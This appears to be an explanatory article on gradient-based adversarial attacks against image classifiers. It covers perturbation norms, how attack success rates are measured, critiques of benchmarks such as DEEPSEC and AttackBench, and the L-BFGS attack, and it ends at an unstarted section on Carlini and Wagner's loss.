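# Success Rates of Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks at Small Perturbation Sizes and Their Implications for Defences

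## Background: adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They added a faint pattern to each of several photographs that a neural network had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled them all "ostrich". The photographs looked unchanged to the eye. Across 64 such images, the typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

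A gradient-based attack uses the model's derivatives to find adversarial perturbations. Researchers limit the size of the perturbation, measure how often the attack succeeds within that limit, and use this success rate to judge defences. The rate is easy to measure incorrectly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be mistaken. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers and may not apply to models that handle text or sound.

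### From pixels to a label

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1.

An image classifier is a function that turns this list into probabilities, one for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where x is the image and Z(x) is a list of raw scores called logits. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability,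 which here is cat.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. For this cat, the loss is about 0.41. If a change to the image shifts the logits to 1, 2 and 0, the loss rises to 1.41 and the predicted label becomes dog.

Training and attacking a network both use the gradient of the loss, which is a list of slopes. Training computes the slopes with respect to the weights (the network's adjustable internal numbers) and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased. If the entry is 2, raising the pixel value by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss. Backpropagation, the standard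 algorithm for training networks, computes all the entries in one run. The slopes are accurate only near the image used to compute them.

### Attackers and defences

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and any defence, and so can compute the gradient. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Black-box attacks often rely on transfer, in which an adversarial example made against one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found that this happens frequently. Defences normally have to withstand white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues justify this requirement by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume that an opponent will learn how the system works.

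A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, since any output that satisfies a targeted attack also satisfies an untargeted one. On a dataset with many similar classes, an untargeted success may be trivial. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, noted that such an attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

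A defence is any change to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to protect against adversarial examples. Testing a defence requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. If the designers claim resistance to changes up to some size, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack that makes a larger change as a break.

### Measuring a change

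The two most common measures of a perturbation's size are the L∞ and L2 norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

Suppose an image has four pixel values and a perturbation changes them by +0.03, −0.03, +0.03 and 0. The perturbation's L∞ norm is 0.03, and its L2 norm is the square root of 3 × 0.0009, or about 0.052. A perturbation that changes one value by 0.052 and leaves the other three alone has about the same L2 norm, but its L∞ norm is 0.052.

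In real images the two measures differ much more, so a perturbation size means little without its norm. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Moving every one of them by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5 on the same image would let an attacker move every value by only about 2.3/255, or a single value by half its range.

Researchers write the limit on the change as ε (epsilon). Some give it in steps out of 255, and others divide by 255 to put it on a 0-to-1 scale. One step is about 0.004, four are about 0.016, eight about 0.031 and sixteen about 0.063. Some models rescale their inputs again, so multiplying ε by 255 can give the wrong number of steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give an ε of 0.007 for a well-known image in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Multiplying by 255 gives about 1.8 steps, but the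 figure corresponds to a single step after their network's own conversion of the pixels.

The early attacks differ in which norm they use and how thoroughly they search. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to look for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that produces a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of its slope. Kurakin and colleagues extended this to the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps and clips the result after each one so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

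### The usual test sizes and what people see

Most published success rates come from three labelled image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The customary L∞ limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, kept the L∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, added an L2 limit of 0.5 for the same dataset, and set an L∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet.

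| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Usual L∞ limit in steps of 255 | Same limit, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey, 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes | 784 | about 76 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 3,072 | 8 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs, often cut to 224 × 224 pixels, 1,000 classes | 150,528 | 4 | 0.016 |

The MNIST limit is much larger than the others. It is workable because the digits are almost pure black and white, so each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink". Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people can read the digits without difficulty at 0.25, although the change is obvious. According to *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), the distortion is clearly perceptible above 0.3.

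*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes changes to CIFAR-10 images as barely detectable at 16/255 and the class as hard to recognise at 30/255. Kurakin and colleagues thought that changes of up to 16/255 to ImageNet images look like slight noise, if people notice them at all. Both descriptions are the researchers' impressions of their own images.

Experiments on larger photographs suggest that people can sometimes see changes of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels and asked which ones had been altered. The participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, but caught a majority at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports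 that, with photographs of faces, people did no better than chance at 4/255 and answered correctly about 61% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images were altered flagged only 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

The results vary widely for a single value of ε. The images differed, as did the instructions (Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants examples of what to look for), but the attack itself clearly matters. The 2026 study also asked people to pick the 20 most altered of 40 images, each perturbed at 16/255 by one of four attacks. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another. Papers often call perturbations "imperceptible", which is fair at 1/255 but doubtful at 8/255.

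Inconspicuous changes can also have some effect on people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two versions of one photograph, perturbed by 2 to 16 steps, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. People chose the version that an attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. This bias appeared in a forced choice between near-identical pictures, and it is a much weaker effect than mistaking a truck for a cat.

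### Why researchers test small changes

With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a model that answered "dog" would be right. Researchers therefore keep the change so small that the original label must still hold, and count every changed answer as an error. Szegedy and colleagues started from this premise, and Croce and colleagues say that the standard limits exist to preserve the true label. For the argument to hold, people must still be able to tell what the image shows, though they may well notice that something is off.

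The argument is strongest for the smallest perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image file discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should not respond to a change below that size.

At the standard perturbation sizes, an attack sometimes changes an image enough that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which their most robust model failed under attack at 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label them. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer fitted their original label, either because they had become ambiguous or because most of the judges chose the same wrong class as the model. The panel was very small, and the images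 came from attacks on an unusually robust model, which tend to change images in ways that are meaningful to people. Still, 727 is about 7% of the 10,000 test images, which is enough to matter when comparing well-defended models that differ by a few points, but far too few to account for an attack that fools an undefended model on nearly every image.

A similar problem arises on ImageNet at 16/255, which was once the normal perturbation size for tests on that dataset. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows an attack of that size erasing the kerbs beside a bobsled and adding faint new objects to the white background. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines the reverse problem on MNIST, using norm-limited changes designed to alter the digit people see without changing the model's answer.

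These cases all arise because a norm only roughly measures how visible a change is to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but for most images it is a large change in either norm. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) compared large calculated perturbations of CIFAR-10 images with random noise of the same L2 norm. A separate classifier, used in place of a human viewer, still recognised about 49% of the images after the calculated perturbation but only about 15% after the noise.

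The more serious objection is that real attackers may not need imperceptible perturbations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Spammers build their images from scratch. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

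Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change setting is highly limited and does not match real threats well. But they argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Within a single norm this follows logically, because every change within a limit of 4/255 is also within a limit of 8/255. For stickers and cropped video it is a judgement, though it is hard to dispute, because an attacker who may do anything to an image may also make a tiny change to it.

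A model that resists small changes is not necessarily secure. Croce and colleagues call such resistance necessary but not sufficient, and a model that withstands every change of 8/255 may still misread a stop sign with a sticker on it. Gilmer and colleagues are therefore right to doubt that resisting invisible changes makes a sign classifier safer if it also leads to more mistakes on ordinary signs. But their objection weakens claims of security much more than reports of failure, and failures at small sizes are still easy to find. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, describes resistance to norm-limited changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

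## How an attack's success rate is measured

Papers can report the result of a single experiment as several quite different percentages. Suppose a classifier correctly labels M = 800 of N = 1,000 test images, and an attack at a fixed ε then makes it misclassify K = 600 of those 800.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | M / N | 80% |
| Attack success rate | K / M | 75% |
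| Robust accuracy | (M − K) / N | 20% |
| Drop in accuracy | K / N | 60 points |
| Error rate under attack | (N − M + K) / N | 80% |

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate (here 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), so a reader can calculate any one of these figures from the other two.

Papers define "success rate" differently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) uses K / M for untargeted attacks but divides by all N images for targeted ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al.) always divides by N and counts an image that the model already gets wrong as a success with a perturbation of size zero. In the example, this convention gives a 20% success rate before any image is perturbed.

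The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between defences. Dong and colleagues ran DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for small perturbations, on two defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. One defence, RSE, adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. The other, Convex, trains the network so that some of its resistance can be proved. RSE had the higher robust accuracy, 35.9% to 32.9%, but it also had the higher clean accuracy, 86.1% to 66.3%. The attack's success rate, counted over the images each model classified correctly before the attack, works out at 58% against RSE and 50% against Convex.

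For most purposes robust accuracy is the better measure, because an attack can have a low success rate even on a model that classifies few inputs correctly to begin with. For example, no attack succeeds on a model that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat", although its clean accuracy is only 10%.

### Fixed limits and minimum distances

Some attacks, such as FGSM and BIM, work within a fixed ε, and the tester counts how many images end up with a wrong label. Others, such as L-BFGS, look for the smallest perturbation that works, and the tester records its size for each image.

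The two approaches measure the same thing. An image has an adversarial example within ε exactly when its minimum distance is at most ε, so the true success rate at ε is the share of images whose minimum distance is at most ε. Plotting this share for every ε gives a success-against-ε curve.

This invented example has ten images that the model classifies correctly before any attack. Distances are L∞ norms in steps of 1/255, and the example ignores rounding to whole steps. The last three columns show what two imperfect attacks, A and B, find.

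| Image | True minimum distance | Found by A | Found by B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

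Based on the true distances, the success rate is 20% at ε = 1, 60% at ε = 4 and 80% at ε = 8. The median distance is 2.8 steps, the perturbation size at which the success rate reaches 50%. The mean is higher, at 6.0, mostly because of image 10. Without that image, the mean would be 3.7 and the median 2.4.

Results from Dong and colleagues show the same link. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with BIM and found a median distance of 0.030, or about 7.7 steps. At 8 steps the model's robust accuracy was 48.3%, so it misclassified slightly more than half the images, as the median implies.

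If an attack finds minimum distances, the tester only has to sort them and count how many fall at or below each ε to draw the curve. For a fixed-ε attack, the tester runs a binary search on each image, halving ε if the attack succeeds and raising it if the attack fails, until the threshold is clear. This assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε also succeeds at every larger ε, which is true of an ideal attack but not of every real one.

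The curve can also be used to find mistakes in the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that success never falls as ε grows and that it reaches 100% once the limit is large enough. An L∞ limit of half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, so if a model still beats random guessing at that limit, the attack is faulty.

Dong and colleagues give another reason to prefer curves to single figures: the ranking of two defences can reverse as ε grows. Of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, TRADES had the higher accuracy at an ε of 0.05 (about 13 steps) and the lower accuracy at 0.15 (about 38 steps). The advice is sound, but this reversal matters little because people would struggle to recognise many of the images at 38 steps. Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of iterations or queries an attack uses, which shows whether a defence stops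 an attack or only slows it down.

### Why several attacks count as one

When an attack finds an adversarial example within ε, it proves that the model is vulnerable on that image. When it fails, there may be no such example, or the attack may have missed it. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the true success rate, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Only a mathematical proof can put an upper bound on the true success rate.

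In the invented example at ε = 4, attack A succeeds on four images (1, 2, 3 and 5) and attack B on three (1, 3 and 4). Their average success rate is 35%, which is the expected rate for an attacker who picks one of the two at random. A real attacker can try both and use whichever works. Counting an image as broken if either attack breaks it gives 50%. The true rate is 60%, because a perturbation within ε = 4 also exists for image 6, but neither attack finds it.

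The right way to combine attacks is to count an image as a success if any of them fools the model on it, and then compute the share of images that count. Adding a weak attack lowers the average success rate across attacks but can't lower this combined rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the combined rate, although they note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. All the attacks must use the same norm and the same ε, or the combined rate has no clear meaning.

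### The DEEPSEC dispute

DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, shows that these measurements can go wrong. Ling and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, with results for 16 attacks and 13 defences. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) argued that the results were fundamentally flawed.

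DEEPSEC's most serious flaw is that it generated adversarial examples against an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them, even though it described these tests as white-box. This measures how well the examples transfer between models. A defence can do well on such a test and still fail against an attacker who computes gradients on the defended model itself. Carlini notes that most of the defences in the study had 0% robust accuracy against the best attacks then known.

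The replay also distorted the denominators, because DEEPSEC counted only the adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended model. One attack, LLC, takes a single step towards the class the model considers least likely, and ILLC does the same in many small steps. Against one adversarially trained model, DEEPSEC gave LLC a 39% success rate and ILLC only 16.3%, although ILLC is much stronger. Carlini points out that the 39% was out of 134 images and the 16.3% was out of all 1,000, so LLC fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

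DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average result over all attacks. On CIFAR-10, this put a weak form of adversarial training ahead of all other defences, including the method of Mądry and colleagues, which holds up better under direct attack. DEEPSEC also averaged across different norms. Carlini explains that a score of 60% therefore means that an attacker who picks a norm at random, then picks a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time.

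Several of DEEPSEC's attacks and at least one of its defences didn't work as they should. On MNIST at 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM, while Carlini reached 66% on the same model with a fresh implementation. DEEPSEC's rates for BIM and for PGD, a close relative of BIM that starts from a random point, were 75.6% and 82.4%, where earlier work had reported 100%. Its version of the defence of Mądry and colleagues used a smaller network, trained partly on clean images and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. The CIFAR-10 tests also used perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2, which are about three and six times the usual size and too large for the results to mean much.

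Carlini checked only four attacks and one defence in the code, but found a significant flaw in each. The results still give some information about how well adversarial examples transfer from undefended models, and Carlini accepts them for that purpose.

### Targets and top-5 errors

A targeted success rate depends on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an average case, a best case and a worst case. In the average case, the tester picks a wrong class at random for each image. In the other two, the tester tries every wrong class and keeps the easiest for the best case or the hardest for the worst. If an attack on a CIFAR-10 image can reach six of the nine wrong classes within ε, the image counts as a success in the best case and a failure in the worst, and has a two-in-three chance of counting as a success in the average case.

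Trying all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet as targets takes a lot of computation, so testers usually draw one at random, as Dong and colleagues do. Small changes to this rule can greatly affect the measured success rate. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, letting the tester draw again after a failure, up to five attempts, raises the rate from 50% to 97%.

In theory, a targeted attack on the easiest target class is equivalent to an untargeted attack, but in practice the results can differ. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the true class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another class, and the second approach sometimes finds an adversarial example that the first misses.

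ImageNet results also use two measures of error. A top-1 error means the model's first choice is wrong, and a top-5 error means the true class isn't among its five most probable classes. An attack that moves the true class from first place to third therefore causes only a top-1 error. On the same images, the top-5 error rate can never exceed the top-1 rate. The gap between them is probably widest for untargeted attacks at small ε, which often just swap the true class with a similar one.

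### How many images, and which ones

Many ImageNet studies attack only 1,000 images to save computing time. If the true success rate is p and the tester draws n images at random, the standard error of the measured rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a rate of 50% and 1,000 images, this is 1.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. With the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the margin is 1 point. With DEEPSEC's 134 images and a rate of 39%, it is about 8 points. At very small ε, an attack may fail on all 1,000 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

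An attack's success rate can vary between runs by more than the choice of images would explain. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Drawing a new set of 1,000 images for each run would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. DEEPSEC published no error bars, and many of the differences between its attacks were too small to distinguish from that much noise.

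The measured success rate also depends on which images are attacked, though less than one well-known figure suggests. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) collected the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven models all classified correctly, and tested how often adversarial examples made on one model transferred to another. They computed the transfer rate for 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each, and the highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce roughly the same gap. With a rate near 50%, the two most extreme of 10,000 random samples should lie about 12 points apart, while nearly all the others fall within 3 or 4 points of the average.

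Their more useful finding is that the attacks needed smaller perturbations and transferred more often on images where a model's second most probable class was close in probability to its first. Any rule for selecting test images that favours confident predictions will therefore lower the measured success rate. A common rule of this kind is to test only images that several models all classify correctly. In this experiment, it removed 62% of the validation set.

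Deliberately selecting the test images can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) began with 434,337 Flickr photographs that three networks had all labelled correctly. They kept the 15,554 that all three still labelled correctly after a PGD attack at 0.01, or about 2.6 steps. They then attacked an undefended fourth network, VGG-16, which had played no part in the selection. On random ImageNet images, PGD at 0.01 cut its accuracy from about 71% to below 1%, a success rate of at least 99%. On the selected images, its accuracy fell from 99% to 54%, a success rate of about 45%. Few researchers would filter images this aggressively, but the experiment shows why a paper should state how it chose its images.

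### AttackBench

A tester also needs to know which attack to run. New attacks are usually published with evidence that they beat older ones, but the comparisons use different models, code and computing budgets. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, to compare attacks on equal terms. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran these implementations untargeted, with default settings, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, most of them defended.

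Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. That allows about 1,000 steps for a typical attack. AttackBench wraps the model to count queries, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found. For attacks that need a fixed ε, it also searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

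It then scores each attack by its "optimality". For every image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, just as the last column of the invented table does for A and B. These distances define the best known curve of robust accuracy against ε, which reaches zero at some size ε₀. Let R be the area under an attack's own curve from 0 to ε₀, R* the area under the best known curve, and c the model's clean accuracy. The score is

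(c × ε₀ − R) / (c × ε₀ − R*)

An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial example up to ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over models.

When every image starts out correctly classified, the area under a curve equals the mean distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. In the invented example, ε₀ is 30 and the means are 7.40 for A, 8.17 for B and 6.69 for the best of both, which gives optimality scores of 97% for A and 94% for B. Yet at ε = 4, B breaks only three of the five images that the two attacks break between them. One very resistant image extends the scale so far that misses at small sizes barely lower the score, so a high optimality score doesn't guarantee a nearly correct success rate at a small ε.

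The best L∞ scores were as follows.

| CIFAR-10 | Score | ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGDt | 97.6% | APGDt | 99.2% |
| APGD | 97.5% | PDPGD | 98.2% |
| BIM | 94.6% | FMN | 98.2% |
| PGD | 93.2% | BIM | 98.0% |
| PDPGD | 90.8% | APGD | 97.0% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGDt runs APGD against several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. PDPGD and FMN search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. BIM, which dates from 2016, still does well with 1,000 steps and a search over ε. FGSM scored only 62.9% on CIFAR-10. DDN adjusts the length of the perturbation separately from its direction. For L2 perturbations, it came first on ImageNet and tied with APGD on CIFAR-10.

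Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient, so that its raw size doesn't determine how far the attack moves, and that none of the winners uses a fixed step size. No attack scored 100%, which is another reason to combine several. The ranking also depends on the rules. Every attack was limited to 2,000 queries, even those that normally run for 10,000 steps, such as Carlini and Wagner's, and nobody adapted any attack to a particular defence.

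Implementations of the same attack differed widely in strength. On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, the original code for APGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. The original maximised the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version used a loss based on differences between logits by default. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, APGD scored 90.9% in the original code but about 26% in another library. That library restarted the attack five times from random points instead of running it once, so it ran out of queries before it could try smaller perturbations.

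## The L-BFGS search for the smallest perturbation

The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues looks for the shortest perturbation r that makes a model give an image x a chosen wrong label l. Written as an optimisation problem, the task is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the perturbation and f(x + r) is the label the model gives the perturbed image. The last condition, a "box constraint", keeps every pixel value in the valid range.

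### Replacing the label with a loss

The condition on the label makes the problem hard. A label jumps from one class to another, so it has no slope to show an optimiser which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a loss, which changes smoothly and is low when the model favours label l. A common way to write the new problem is

minimise ‖r‖₂² + C × loss(x + r, l) subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

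The weight C sets how much the loss matters relative to the distance. If C is too small, the best perturbation is too small to change the label, and if C is too large, the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. The attack therefore looks for the smallest C that still changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues put the weight on the distance instead, which gives an equivalent problem. However, they describe looking for the smallest weight that works, when their version requires the largest.

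Tabacof and Valle (2015) describe the search in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They start with a tiny weight C and double it until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly try the midpoint between a weight that fails and one that succeeds, until the two are nearly equal.

Suppose a linear model has two classes, and the target class's logit is 4 below the other's. Moving the image in the best direction closes this gap by 2 per unit of distance, so the label changes at a distance of 2. With cross-entropy as the loss, the attack minimises d² + C × ln(1 + e^(4 − 2d)), where d is the distance moved.

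| Weight C | Best distance d | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.23 | no |
| 3 | 1.80 | no |
| 6 | 2.25 | yes |
| 4.5 | 2.08 | yes |
| 3.75 | 1.96 | no |
| 4.125 | 2.02 | yes |

The search converges to C = 4 and a distance of 2, which is the right answer. Szegedy and colleagues note that the method is exact whenever the loss is convex, which roughly means it has a single valley. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the optimiser may settle in the wrong one and find a distance longer than the true minimum.

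### What the optimiser does

For each value of C, an optimiser has to adjust every pixel value at once. Szegedy and colleagues used a box-constrained version of L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno).

Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, to calculate how far to move, but it needs a table with one entry for every pair of pixel values. For the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, which has 146,523 input values, that table would have over 21 billion entries. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from how the image and the gradient changed over its recent steps. Tabacof and Valle stored both changes for the last 15 steps, or about 4.4 million numbers.

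At each step, L-BFGS computes the gradient, corrects it with the estimated curvature and tries a full step in the resulting direction. It adjusts the step length if the total hasn't fallen enough or the slope is still too steep. Then it stores the new pair and drops the oldest. Tabacof and Valle allowed up to 150 steps for each C and started each run from the previous solution.

The L-BFGS search is slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on a 2015 laptop the attack took over 2 seconds per image for a small MNIST network and over 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network. The paper gives no ImageNet results for the attack.

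### Small perturbations and large noise

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. The networks included several small MNIST models, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and a car detector built on a network trained on YouTube images.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measures distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of values. The average of 0.0065 for 64 AlexNet images is about 1.7 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. On MNIST, the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy to 0% ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 steps.

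Part of the reason the MNIST models look much more resistant is the way distortion is measured. A distortion of 0.058 on 784 values is an L2 norm of about 1.6, while 0.0065 on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is about 2.5. A large image can spread a perturbation of similar L2 norm over many more values.

As a control, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the MNIST training images. The noise's standard deviation is on the same scale as the distortion.

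| MNIST model | Error on clean images | Distortion for 100% error | Error with noise of 0.1 | Error with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
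| Classifier on autoencoder features | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The network with two layers of 100 units misclassified every adversarial image at an average distortion of 0.058, but noise five times as large caused an error rate of only 5%. With noise of 1.0, which left the digits hardly readable, its accuracy was still 51%.

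Geometry explains most of this difference. Noise of 0.1 on 784 values has an L2 norm of about 2.8, which is longer than the typical adversarial perturbation for that network. But because the noise points in a random direction, its component along any particular direction is typically only 0.1. The adversarial perturbation lies entirely along a direction that changes the label. A model's performance on random noise is therefore very weak evidence of how it will perform against an attack.

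Noise doesn't easily undo an attack either. Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three networks and added noise to them. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation before all the images lost their adversarial label. Adversarial examples therefore occupy regions rather than isolated points, although the regions around the original images were even more stable.

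Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, repeated the L-BFGS experiments and found larger distortions. For an MNIST network with two layers of 200 units, the average distortion over 900 adversarial examples was 0.089, compared with the 0.065 reported by Szegedy and colleagues. For the three linear models, Bell's averages of 0.123, 0.178 and 0.278 are nearly twice the originals. For VGG16, a newer network than AlexNet, the average over 112 ImageNet examples was 0.0107, or about 2.7 steps.

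The replication supports the main finding, since these perturbations are still small and the linear model with the heaviest weight decay again needed the largest. But the exact figures depend on how the experiment is run. Bell trained new networks, used a different type of hidden unit and may have searched less thoroughly.

### Why a 100% success rate says little

If the size of the change is unlimited, a working attack should always succeed, because the search can keep raising C until the label changes. When Carlini and Wagner compared attacks that search for minimum distances, they counted an attack as successful "no matter how much change was required". Under that rule, the success rate shows only whether the optimiser failed, which it did if the rate is below 100%.

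The distortion is therefore the informative result, and even its average gives a rough guide to the success rate at a fixed ε. An average of 0.0065 guarantees only that at least half the images needed a distortion of 0.013 or less, because otherwise the average would be higher. The actual share is probably much larger, but calculating it requires the distortion for each image.

A small L2 distortion does not imply a small L∞ norm either. Tabacof and Valle found that the changes made by L-BFGS had much heavier tails than Gaussian noise, so a few pixel values changed far more than the rest. An image with a root-mean-square change of 1.7 steps may therefore contain changes well above 8 steps, in which case it would not count as a success under the usual L∞ limits.

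### Carlini and Wagner's choice of loss

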